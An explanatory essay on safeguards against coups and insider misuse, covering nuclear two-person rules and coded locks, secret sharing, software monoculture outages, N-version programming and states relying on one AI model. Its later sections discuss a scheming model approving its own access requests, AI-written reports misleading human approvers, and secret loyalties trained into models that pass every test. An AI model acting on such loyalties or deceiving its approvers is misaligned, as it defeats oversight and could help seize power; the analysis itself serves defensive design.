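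Outside powers can also support opposing sides. Egypt and Saudi Arabia back Sudan's army. United Nations experts and others say that the UAE supports the RSF, though the UAE denies giving it military aid. Foreign support for both sides has helped sustain the war rather than deter either force from fighting.

An outside counterweight differs most from a domestic one when the ruler himself is trying to take power unlawfully. Yahya Jammeh, the president of the Gambia, refused to leave office after losing an election in December 2016. His own guard obeyed him and so could not check him. ECOWAS sent troops in January 2017, and he gave up without a fight. If one leader controlled all the AI systems that did the work of a state's soldiers and officials, a foreign government might likewise be the only body with a separate command and the means to act, provided he did not control its systems too.

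But foreign governments decide for themselves which rulers deserve protection. ECFR's *When the army comes knocking* notes that Benin's rules had excluded leading opposition candidates from the presidential election due in April 2026, and that a new constitution lengthened the presidential term. The mutineers listed that constitution among their grievances. Nigeria sent aircraft to protect the elected president from a violent coup, but no country intervened militarily over the rules that kept his opponents off the ballot.

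## Two-person rules and coded locks on nuclear weapons

A presidential guard can stop a coup only if its men are willing to fight, and officers who stand aside usually help the plotters. The United States protects its nuclear weapons from its own soldiers with safeguards that let a person prevent misuse by not acting. Under the two-person rule, two authorised people must act together to take a dangerous step, so either can block the other by doing nothing. Coded locks give the same power to someone elsewhere, because the people who hold a weapon cannot use it until that person sends them a code.

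These safeguards make it hard for a rogue captain or a thief to use a weapon. Nobody designed them to restrain the president.

### Two keys and two crews

Wiese's *The myth of the big red button* describes how the US Air Force would launch its land-based Minuteman missiles. Two officers in an underground launch centre first enable a missile with a code. They then turn a key and three launch switches simultaneously to send the missile a single "launch vote". The missile needs votes from two crews in separate centres, so four people have to cooperate. A crew can also try to inhibit a launch, but several other crews together can override it. In case every crew on the ground is compromised, an airborne command post can launch the missiles by radio.

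The second crew is important because two people in one room are a weak check on each other. The keys are several metres apart, and the officers have to turn them within a few seconds of each other, so that one person can't turn both. But in *When your security is too secure*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2025) says he has read that launch officers independently worked out that one of them could fasten a spoon to one key, tie a string to the spoon, and pull the string while turning the other key. This trick can't turn a key in a second launch centre. Blair (2015), himself a former launch officer, writes that crew members routinely slept on duty, in breach of the two-person rule, and that the Air Force knowingly ignored it.

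The Air Force also screens everyone who works with the weapons, to exclude both people who might launch without an order and people who might not turn their keys when ordered. The second officer therefore has a reason to resist a rogue colleague, but the Air Force chose him partly because he will obey a valid order.

The Soviet Union relied more on people from separate organisations. In 1971 Soviet officials declined an American offer of the technology for coded locks. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) describes the system they preferred as three-party control, by the military, the KGB security service and a political officer. This system resembles the overlapping agencies that Quinlivan found in Syria. An officer who wanted to misuse a Soviet weapon had to win over people with different superiors, whereas the two Americans in a launch centre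 belong to the same service.

### Codes held somewhere else

When John F. Kennedy was president, allied aircraft in Europe carried American nuclear weapons, and two-person crews could not ensure American control of them. At a German airfield, American inspectors found a plane on the runway with fully operational nuclear weapons on board and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine, who told the inspectors he would shoot the pilot if the plane suddenly tried to take off. Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist, told the sentry to shoot the bomb instead.

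According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his national security adviser stopped sending nuclear weapons to European allies until plans for locks were under way. On June 6, 1962, Kennedy ordered permissive action links for all weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied troops held them. These locks keep a weapon unusable until someone enters the right code.

Kennedy's order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), came with a paper by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four possible aims for the locks, from easiest to hardest: stopping a single psychotic individual, meeting the legal and political requirements of American control, preventing American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission during a crisis or a battle, and making a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had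 seized it. He thought the available locks would probably stop a lone psychotic and would deter unauthorised use by troops. To keep a group from using a weapon it had captured, engineers would have to make the weapon destroy itself when anyone tampered with the lock.

Wiesner also noted that commanders at any level could hold the codes. Commanders could even give them to the American custodian standing next to the weapon, which would return readiness and control to what they were before the lock. So a lock gives whoever has the code the power to use the weapon, and it protects against the crew only if the crew doesn't have the code.

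American generals strongly opposed the locks. They resented the suggestion that their troops could not be trusted, and they feared that a lock might fail when they needed the weapon. Bellovin thinks they eventually accepted the locks because they could then station nuclear weapons close to the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. The locks are a rare case of a control measure that gave an army something it wanted. Saddam Hussein's restrictions on training, by contrast, gave his officers nothing of military value.

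Installation was slow, though. Some American weapons in Greece or Turkey were still unprotected in 1974, and as late as 1981 half of the locks were mechanical combination locks. A thief trying one combination every five seconds could go through all 10,000 settings of a four-digit lock within 14 hours. Later locks take six or twelve digits and permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. With a hypothetical limit of ten attempts, a thief would have a one in 100,000 chance of guessing a six-digit code. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver reported in a 1987 study that experts believed even a thief with a weapon's drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set it off without the code.

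The newer locks also accept several codes. One code can unlock a particular group of weapons, so commanders can release some and leave the rest locked. Other codes are for training or for disabling a weapon. This helps limit what a crew can do once a war has begun, but it does not remove the danger of an unauthorised launch. An article in War on the Rocks argues that American safeguards concentrate on the time before the president authorises any nuclear use, and that this danger is greater after a first limited strike.

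Submarines were the main exception to the use of coded locks. They are hard to reach by radio, and their weapons are unlikely to be captured at sea, so the navy relied on launch procedures that required most of the crew. One officer could not launch a missile alone, but a crew acting together could have launched one without a code from outside. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), crews did not completely lose this ability until 1997, when the Defense Department finished fitting a coded control device to the missiles.

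### The dispute over eight zeros

In a 2004 essay, Bruce Blair claimed that from 1962 to 1977 the code that unlocked Minuteman missiles was 00000000. He argued that the Air Force worried more about delays to an ordered launch than about an unauthorized one. When press reports repeated the claim in 2013, a U.S. House committee asked the military whether it was true. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the military answered that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

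Blair responded in 2015 by citing the Air Force's own manuals. In the 1973 manual, the eight code wheels on the launch panel normally stood at 00000000. The zeros could have been a resting position that crews changed before a launch, and the panels introduced in 1977 did have a resting position of this kind. But crews following the older launch checklist turned a switch to "enable" and had no step for dialling in a code, which the 1978 checklist included.

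Blair's best evidence is the official 1977 history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force. The command's historians wrote that it had to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from them, so before 1977 the crews already had what they needed to unlock their missiles. The Air Force's denial may be accurate in some narrow sense, but a secret code kept in the launch centre would have been little better than eight zeros at stopping a disloyal crew.

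Blair's charge that the Air Force violated the spirit of Kennedy's order is weaker, because the order covered weapons assigned to NATO commands. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) also shows that in August 1963 officials were still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding whether to put such devices on Minuteman. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that Blair confused locks inside a warhead with controls on the missile that carries it. A thief who removed the warhead would escape the missile's controls but not a lock inside the warhead. Still, Bellovin was not surprised by the zeros, since the Pentagon greatly feared that a faulty code would prevent a launch.

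The reason for the 1977 change is also disputed. Bellovin credits Blair with alerting Congress, but Blair himself attributes the change to a plan to save money. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews, each serving more often, so it decided to let one officer sleep during a shift. With only one officer awake, it needed a code from outside to replace the colleague meant to watch him.

### Always and never

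The political scientist Feaver called the underlying conflict the always/never problem. A government wants its nuclear weapons to work whenever a legitimate authority orders their use, and never otherwise. War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* explains that an extra safeguard against unauthorised use can also delay or prevent an authorised launch, while arrangements that favour speed are easier to abuse.

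Codes held at headquarters stop a rogue crew from using its weapons, but an enemy who destroys the headquarters first could leave the crews with weapons they cannot unlock. Iraq's army had a similar problem in 1986, when its commander at Mehran lost the town while waiting for Baghdad to approve air support.

During the Cold War, American presidents dealt with this danger partly by giving some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. The commander of the North American air defences had this authority, under severe restrictions, from the 1960s until 1992. He could use low-yield weapons against an attack on the United States or Canada after repeated attempts to reach the civilian leadership. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually came to see that "the risks outweighed the benefits".

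Better technology made it easier to give up these permissions. Satellites and radars can now warn of an attack within minutes, and flying command posts can send orders if the Pentagon's command centre is destroyed. A government that can count on reaching its forces has less need to let them act alone. This suggests that a state can sometimes make a stricter rule workable by investing in communications, though it does not fully resolve Feaver's problem.

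### The president needs nobody's agreement

The president's exclusive control began partly as a check on the military. In July 1945, the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the order to drop atomic bombs on Japan. Under that order, the air force was to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready, without a new decision by President Harry Truman. Truman took control of any further use in August, and Knight-Boyle thinks his earlier exclusion was probably a major reason. In 1948, the National Security Council adopted a paper that gave the president the decision to use nuclear weapons.

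The US president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. He may consult advisers in an emergency conference, but he can order a strike even if they all object. He identifies himself with codes from a card he carries, and the Pentagon sends the order to the crews. At the launch centre, the two-person rule ensures that no officer carries out the order alone, but it doesn't make anyone there responsible for judging whether the president should have given it.

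Officers must refuse an unlawful order, which provides some protection. But military lawyers review the strike options in advance, so an order to carry out one of them is presumed legal. Even if officers doubt that an order is legal, the Congressional Research Service considers discussion and a changed order more likely than a refusal. General Mark Milley, then the president's chief military adviser, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the chain of communication for a launch but not in the chain of command.

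The usual defence of the president's sole authority to launch is speed. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine in perhaps half that time. Detecting the attack and sending orders would use up part of that time, so the president might have less than ten minutes to decide. The War on the Rocks article on Trump concludes that requiring several people to authorise a launch would be a bad idea even if the president's stability is uncertain.

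This argument is much weaker when nobody has attacked. Feaver distinguishes cases in which the military wakes the president from those in which the president wakes the military. In the second kind, there may be hours or days to consult, so requiring a second signature would do little harm. It would also protect against a president who wanted to start a war to stay in power, or anyone who had gained control of the president's orders. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would restrict the president's power to use nuclear weapons first.

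Relying on one person has a practical weakness as well. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with his code card inside, and the FBI later recovered the card from a hospital bin. Still, Wellerstein (2020) found that practically every nuclear-armed state, like the United States, appears to concentrate the authority in a single head of state.

### When extra guards reduce security

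In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure, even if two guards are better than one. American experts had called for more guards at these sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

The simplest reason is that any guard may be disloyal. Suppose each guard has a 1 percent chance of being willing to help a thief, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are loyal is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of guards, which is about 95 percent for five guards and 37 percent for a hundred. The larger force therefore has about a 63 percent chance of containing at least one traitor, which makes it less secure than the smaller one if any guard can open the vault alone.

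A two-person rule greatly reduces this risk, because a traitor needs a disloyal partner. Two randomly chosen guards would both be disloyal only once in 10,000 pairings. But the force of a hundred has about a 26 percent chance of containing two or more traitors, who could defeat the rule if they arranged to work the same shift. Random pairing prevents them from arranging this. Rotating officers separates plotters in an army in a similar way, but working with strangers harms soldiers in battle much more than it harms guards checking a lock.

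The calculation assumes that guards become disloyal independently of each other, which is often false, because a grievance that turns one guard against his employer may turn his partner too. In 1984, two of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards, both Sikhs, killed her a few months after she had sent the Indian army into the holiest Sikh temple.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* lists three ways Sagan thought adding guards could backfire. The first is common-mode failure, in which a single cause makes several safeguards fail. A B-52 crash in North Carolina in 1961 defeated all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of the plane's bombs. Designers later aimed for less than a one-in-a-million chance that an accident would arm a warhead, by combining two devices that each had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. Multiplying those figures is valid only if the failures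 are independent, so one device responds to a coded signal from the operator and the other to the motion of flight.

The second is shirking. A guard who knows that several others are watching may pay less attention, expecting someone else to notice an intruder. The third is overconfidence. Managers who believe their safeguards will catch any mistake take risks they would otherwise avoid. One officer told Wiese that there are "no single points of failure anywhere in the weapon system". But Blair cites a list of nearly 1,500 incidents with Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, including some deliberate breaches of safety rules. Most may have been minor, but they are a reason to doubt that the system works as well as its designers intended.

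Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security force, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including failures with a shared cause. A simulation can show that an argument is consistent, but its results depend on its assumptions about how guards behave. Sagan's argument is therefore best taken as advice to check what an extra guard would add. A guard with different superiors and a separate source of information adds more than one who copies his colleague.

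### Splitting a secret among several people

A two-person rule is one case of *k*-of-*n* authorisation, in which any *k* members of a group of *n* can approve an action. The choice of *k* and *n* affects both sides of the always/never problem. To use invented figures, suppose each person has a 1 percent chance of being disloyal and a 5 percent chance of being out of reach when needed, and that all these chances are independent.

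| Approvals needed | Chance that enough people are disloyal to act without permission | Chance that too few people can be reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% |

Requiring two people to approve an action instead of one makes misuse much rarer but nearly doubles the chance that nobody can act. If any two of three people can approve it, both problems are less likely than with a single approver, though collecting two approvals takes longer than collecting one.

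An organisation also has to stop people who share a secret from using it alone. Some early permissive action links let two people each hold half of a four-digit code. This is crude because either person has only 100 combinations left to try, instead of 10,000.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The organiser picks a random number, say 3, and uses it as the slope of the line 7 + 3*x*. She calculates the line's values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16, and gives each person the remainder when one of these is divided by 11. The three people receive 10, 2 and 5.

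Two points determine a line. The first two people subtract 10 from 2 and get −8, which is equivalent to 3 because only remainders after division by 11 count. The slope is therefore 3, and subtracting it from 10 gives the secret, 7. The first person alone knows only that the line passes through 10 at *x* = 1. For every possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one slope fits that point, so her share gives her no information about the secret. To require three people, the organiser uses a curve with an *x*² term, which takes three points to determine. Real systems use the same arithmetic with very large numbers.

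Shamir's method protects a secret only while it is in pieces. Once two people have combined their shares, anyone who sees the result can use it alone. The internet's root-key ceremony avoids this problem by using a machine that never releases the key in readable form. Computers rely on this key to check that the internet's central directory of addresses is genuine. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps the machines at two sites in the United States. At each site, seven volunteers from the internet community, mostly from other organisations and countries, control access to the smart cards that activate the machine, and at least three of them must attend. ICANN films the ceremony and publishes the recordings. Another seven volunteers hold shares that would help to restore a lost key, and five of them would be enough.

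The volunteers are nearly outside ICANN's chain of command, because ICANN does not employ them and cannot easily order them to attend. But the key-signing ceremony is slow, and in February 2020 a faulty safe delayed one for several days. The delay did no harm because ICANN prepares signatures months ahead, but a missile crew could not wait that long.

### Approval for access to AI model weights

AI developers have adopted similar rules for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it on other computers without the developer's safeguards. OpenAI said in June 2024 that its staff need approval from more than one person to access storage containing weights. Anthropic included two-party authorisation for access to weights among the security measures it announced in May 2025. In the same month, however, it revised its security standard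 to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, roughly meaning employees who have or could obtain access to the systems that handle the weights.

A rule of this kind can stop one employee from stealing a model, but it is less useful against people who direct the model as part of their work. A manager who wants to give a model a secret loyalty can try to alter its training without copying any weights, so a second person would also have to approve changes to training and to the instructions the model receives. Even then, both approvers may report to the same chief executive. If the chief executive can replace them, they restrain him little more than launch crews restrain a president.

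Developers may also want AI systems to approve requests, because they respond immediately and are always available. If both approvers are instances of the same model, however, the two-person rule adds little protection. A request that deceives one would very probably deceive the other, and a scheming model could approve its own requests. If each approver wrongly accepts one in a hundred harmful requests, two independent approvers would both accept only one in 10,000, while two copies of the same model might both accept almost one in a hundred.

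Requiring a second human approver adds little protection if both approvers rely on a report that the AI system wrote. Even loyal, attentive approvers may approve a theft of model weights if the report describes it as routine maintenance. American missile warning is a better model. Officers compare data from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, with data from ground radars, which track the missiles in flight, so a fault in one kind of sensor is unlikely to affect the other. Similarly, one approver could check a request for access to the weights against records that the AI system cannot alter. Waiting for a second source takes time. In missile warning, the radars may not detect an attack until about ten minutes after launch, and a president under pressure may decide before then.

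## Software shared by many institutions

Institutions with separate chains of command can look independent while relying on the same software supplier. On July 19, 2024, computers failed at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres around the world. No single authority ran these institutions, but they all used security software from CrowdStrike, an American company that had sent out a faulty update.

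The outage was an accident, but it shows a limit of coup-proofing. If two armies automatically install updates from the same supplier, that supplier can change the software of both, even when the armies are under separate ministries.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that monitors a customer's computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so it can observe the whole machine and start before malicious software does. An error in that part can crash the computer.

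CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It releases new versions of the program in stages, and customers can keep some machines one or two versions behind. It also sends frequent instructions about what activity to look for, so that the sensor can respond to new kinds of attack. Before the outage, these instructions did not go out in stages, and customers had much less control over when they arrived. A hospital that held back new versions as a precaution could still receive faulty instructions.

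The July 19 update was a set of such instructions. It required the sensor to check 21 values, but the sensor supplied only 20. When the sensor tried to read the twenty-first, it read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed. Several checks had missed the mismatch because none of them tested whether the sensor supplied a twenty-first value. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that in every test, and in four earlier sets of instructions that had worked, the twenty-first field accepted any value, so the sensor never had to read it. A separate program that inspects instructions before release was built on the wrong assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 values.

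CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. The withdrawal protected machines that had not yet received the update, but many of the others could no longer restart properly and needed repair by hand. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines.

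Many of those machines ran essential services. *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the record of a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing, mentions cancelled surgeries, disrupted 911 emergency lines and federal agencies that could not reach some of their data. It cites an estimate that the outage affected a quarter of the 500 largest American companies and caused $5.4 billion in losses. CrowdStrike had only 17.7 percent of the market for this type of security software, so a supplier can disable many institutions at once without being close to a monopoly.

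CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair on July 22. According to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97 percent of the company's Windows sensors were back online by July 24 and about 99 percent by July 29.

The CrowdStrike outage affected airlines very differently. KQED's *Why Is Delta Air Lines Still Struggling to Recover* (2024) reports that Southwest and Alaska, which did not use CrowdStrike, cancelled relatively few flights. United cancelled nearly 1,500 but was almost back to normal by the following Monday. Fortune (2024) reported that Delta cancelled more than 7,000 because its crew-scheduling program could not catch up with all the changes. Delta's chief executive said that the company relied more heavily on CrowdStrike and Microsoft than any other airline. OPB's *Delta’s CEO says the CrowdStrike outage cost the airline $500 million* (2024) reports that he also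 said staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. Delta's managers had full authority over the company and strong reasons to restore service, but they had lost the means to do it quickly.

### An update that appeared to work

CrowdStrike now sends new instructions to a small group of machines first and checks for signs of trouble before moving on to larger groups. If the first group had contained 1 percent of the affected machines, the July update would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. However, machines in the last group wait longer for protection against a new attack. Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out at the hearing that another security company, Symantec, had begun releasing its updates gradually after a similar failure in 2007.

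Staged release catches a bad update only if the update causes visible problems in the first group to receive it. The updates used in the SolarWinds intrusion, which came to light in 2020, caused none. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, compares the intrusion with the CrowdStrike outage because both involved widely used support software. SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that many federal agencies used to monitor their networks. According to TCG's *CrowdStrike Lessons*, intruders had hidden a backdoor in Orion's updates by February 2020, which gave them access to the systems of customers who installed the updates. The US government later attributed the operation to Russian intelligence.

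Orion kept working normally. Up to 18,000 customers installed a compromised update, but the intruders went further into the networks of only about a hundred companies and nine federal agencies. Orion, which let the intruders in, was also the program the agencies used to monitor those networks. The security company FireEye, itself a victim, discovered the intrusion in December 2020, after the intruders had been inside some networks for months.

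Anyone planning to seize a government would find this kind of access more useful than a sudden crash, because they could prepare it long in advance without alerting anyone. An AI model with a secret loyalty could reach many ministries in the same way, through an update that passes every test. But access alone does not give an intruder control of an agency. The SolarWinds intruders mainly gathered information, and to take over an agency's work they would have had to do something its staff could notice and resist.

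### Why more copies add little protection

Engineers often estimate the risk of common-mode failure with a simple formula. Suppose there are *k* safeguards, each of which fails with probability *q*. A share *b* of these failures comes from a common cause that disables every safeguard at once, and the rest are independent. All the safeguards fail together if the common cause occurs, which has probability *bq*, or if each fails separately. The chance of losing all of them is therefore about

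*bq* + ((1 − *b*)*q*)^*k*.

The sum is very slightly too high because both things can happen at once. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are completely independent, the chance that all three fail together is 0.001. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, that chance rises to about 0.011, more than ten times as high. The table shows that adding more safeguards of the same kind would help little.

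| Arrangement | Chance that everything fails |
| --- | --- |
| Three safeguards, no common cause | 0.10% |
| Three safeguards, a tenth of failures from a common cause | 1.07% |
| Ten safeguards, a tenth of failures from a common cause | 1.00% |
| The three in the second row, plus a separate one that fails 20% of the time | 0.21% |

Adding seven more safeguards of the same kind hardly changes the risk, because the common cause disables them too. Adding one safeguard that doesn't share that cause cuts the risk to a fifth, even though it is twice as likely to fail as any of the others.

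The formula assumes that a common cause always disables the whole group. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, a guide to reliability software, notes this limitation and describes another model that gives separate probabilities to cases in which only some members fail together. A more serious problem for takeovers is that *b* describes accidents. Someone who wants to disable every safeguard will look for whatever the safeguards have in common, so the share of failures with a common cause could be close to 1, and three safeguards would then give little more protection than a single safeguard.

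### The server that happened to be offline

On June 27, 2017, the NotPetya malware crippled the network of Maersk, the Danish shipping company, within seven minutes. Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* explains that the attackers had taken over the update system of an accounting program used by most companies doing business in Ukraine. Maersk still controlled its ships but could not take bookings normally or process containers at many of its port gates.

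Maersk had backups of most of its servers, but not of its domain controllers, the servers that record who may use which system. It had about 150 of these, according to WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018). They automatically copied changes to each other so that any one could replace the rest. This protected well against a fire or a broken disk, but NotPetya wiped all the connected ones together.

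One domain controller survived in Ghana because a blackout had disconnected it before the attack (Bekker, 2018). The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data to England, and none of its staff had a British visa. So one employee flew to Nigeria with a hard drive and handed it to a colleague, who took it to London, according to Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018).

The details are uncertain. Maersk's security chief, in a talk reported by Dark Reading, placed the office that escaped the attack in Lagos, and BTW Media notes that the Ghana story comes from journalists rather than an official investigation. But in each account, a power cut saved the data. Maersk then reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, and put the cost at $250 million to $300 million.

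The server was valuable that day because the attack could not reach it, although a server that a blackout can disable is ordinarily a poor one. In this it resembled the unreliable but separate safeguard in the table. An organisation can create this separation deliberately by keeping a copy of its essential records disconnected. The copy will be out of date, and it is exposed to attack whenever someone connects it to update it, so a careful organisation keeps several copies and connects only one at a time.

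People also need a way to communicate that does not depend on the failed system. It should not depend on one or two commanders either, because plotters can seize them, as they did in Benin. A government could give its guard units, courts and broadcasters radios from a different supplier and a list of several people to call. Unlike the Saudi National Guard's separate radios, this backup channel should let separate forces exchange news without letting one command another.

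Someone must also know how to work without the main system. Maersk's staff kept cargo moving with manual workarounds. If AI systems did most of a ministry's work for ten years, most officials might no longer know how to do it, and a disconnected copy of the records would then be of little use.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Copies of a program share its flaws, so engineers have tried N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the result. In the 1980s Airbus used two separately written programs to control the A310's wing slats and flaps, and the Swedish state railways used the same method for signals around Gothenburg. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

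In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random cases and compared its answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

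Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 130 expected if they had failed independently. In some cases, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that the versions failed independently at the 99 percent confidence level.

Their results also allow a rough estimate of how much voting would have helped. A version chosen at random failed about 700 times in a million cases. In a group of three chosen at random, two or more failed together about 37 times in a million. A majority vote among three programs by different authors would therefore have reduced failures nearly twentyfold. If the failures had been independent, as the usual calculation assumes, two or more would have failed together only about once in a million cases, and voting would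 have reduced failures more than six hundredfold.

Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make similar mistakes in the hard parts of a problem. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, they got surprisingly similar answers. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that small differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent shared failures.

The programmers in the experiment were students, most with only a few months' work experience, and they all wrote the same small program. Experienced teams might share fewer mistakes, but the paper reporting the experiment also cites a report of shared faults in about half of the European systems that used redundant software in practice. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson called their criticisms inaccurate in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight &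 Leveson Experiment*.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can show that versions fail independently when failures are extremely rare, as they must be in the most critical systems. If a system fails on average once in a billion hours, for example, testers running a single copy would expect to wait about 114,000 years for a failure.

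Interest in the method has revived because language models can write many versions of a program cheaply, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. Cost was once the main obstacle. Different versions still share mistakes, however, and language models may make correlated errors of their own.

Designers also have to decide what happens when two versions disagree. On the A310, a large enough difference disconnected the system, and the crew could land safely without it. Near Gothenburg, the signals turned red. Both solutions require a safe way to stop. An army under attack has none, and if its command system shut down at every disagreement, a plotter could paralyse it by corrupting one version.

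### One supplier or several

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, applied this reasoning to whole countries. They argued that a monoculture, in which nearly all computers run one company's operating system, exposes nearly all of them to the same attack at once. They concluded that Microsoft's dominance endangered national infrastructure as well as its customers, and recommended using a wider range of systems. Route Fifty's *Microsoft and cotton* (2003) describes their comparison with American cotton farmers, who planted new strains to resist the boll weevil.

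The report's sponsor was a trade association whose members included competitors of Microsoft. This is a reason to read the report's recommendations carefully, but it does not affect the argument about shared flaws. Geer left his job as chief technology officer of the security company @Stake the day before publication, and the company said the report did not reflect its views.

Opponents reply that using several suppliers introduces several sets of flaws. Whether this makes a takeover easier depends on how many systems an intruder must break into. Suppose the intruder has a 10 percent chance of breaking into any one product. If a ministry runs three products on one network, and a flaw in any of them exposes the rest, the chance of breaking into the network rises to 27 percent. If three ministries with separate networks each use a different product, the intruder still has a 27 percent chance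 of getting into at least one ministry, but only a 0.1 percent chance of getting into all three. If all three used the same product, one flaw might give the intruder a 10 percent chance of getting into them all.

If three ministries buy software from different suppliers, it becomes easier to steal a document they all hold, because one weak system is enough, but harder to disable all three. A coup usually falls between these cases, because plotters need to capture only a few important places and can win if everyone else stands aside. It is most useful for the offices that plotters must capture to run different software from the forces that would resist them. If the defence ministry and the presidential guard run different software, an intruder who controls the ministry's machines does not automatically control the guard's.

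Another objection to using several suppliers is the cost of training staff on more than one system. A ministry with a small security team may also protect two products worse than it would protect one. Information is also easier to share within a single supplier's network. CrowdStrike told Congress that its customers benefit from "community immunity", because an attack it detects against one customer helps it protect the others. A customer of a smaller supplier gets less of that warning. This sharing helps against ordinary criminals, but it depends on the supplier being trustworthy and its updates being safe.

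Microsoft adopted a partial solution within a single product. According to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), the company announced in 2006 that Windows Vista would scramble the arrangement of its code to make an attack that worked on one machine less likely to work on another. Geer saw this as vindication. But scrambling code does not protect against someone who controls the supplier's updates.

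### Dependencies that outages revealed in 2025

An institution that buys from different companies may still depend on a supplier those companies share. On June 12, 2025, a faulty policy change spread through Google's cloud service within seconds and crashed a program that checks incoming requests. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, also lost several services because one of its storage systems relied on Google. A customer who used Cloudflare as a backup for Google could have lost both.

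Redundancy caused an outage at Amazon on October 20, 2025. Amazon ran several copies of the program that updates the internet addresses of an important database service, so that the others could take over if one failed. A slow copy replaced a new address record with an old one, and another copy then deleted the old record as out of date. This left the database with no address and caused hours of disruption for banks, messaging services and government websites that relied on Amazon. Each copy worked as intended, but the designers had not allowed for this combination of actions.

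On November 18, 2025, more than a year after CrowdStrike had adopted staged releases, Cloudflare distributed an oversized file across its network, and the software that read it crashed. Engineers first suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, happened to fail at the same time. They took several hours to restore normal service.

During a takeover, people could mistake an attack for an ordinary outage. If officials in several ministries lost their systems on the same morning, they would probably assume that a supplier had sent out another bad update and wait for the repair. A counterweight that depended on the same supplier could lose its best chance to act while it waited. It would need a way to check the explanation with people outside the failed network, and a rule for when to stop waiting.

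## One AI model in every institution

A shared security program can crash the army's and the guard's computers at the same time. A shared AI model could do more damage because it would also do the work of the institutions that use it. Suppose the army, police, intelligence service and state auditors all run instances of one model. Each institution keeps its own minister, budget and chain of command, but the same model plans the army's movements, monitors for plots and checks the accounts.

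Such a state can still resist a self-coup if the model reliably refuses unlawful orders, because it would refuse them in all four institutions and the president would find no willing agency. But the four institutions together would protect the state no better than the model does alone. Saudi Arabia's forces stopped checking one another in much the same way in 2017, when one prince gained control of them all.

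### Three causes that copies share

*Trained dispositions* are in the model before any ministry receives it. Every instance runs on the same weights, so if the model tends to cheat under pressure, or to obey whoever sounds in charge, the army's copy and the audit office's copy both have that tendency. Disconnecting a copy from the outside world doesn't remove the tendency.

A secret loyalty is a disposition that someone deliberately put into a model. Quinlivan's plotter risks betrayal each time he approaches another commander, but someone who trains a secret loyalty into a model can have it serve them in every institution that uses it without approaching any officers. They run the risk of betrayal earlier, among the people at the developer who run the training and check the results. Four ministries might each test the model before adopting it and all miss the loyalty if it appears only under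 a condition none of them tried.

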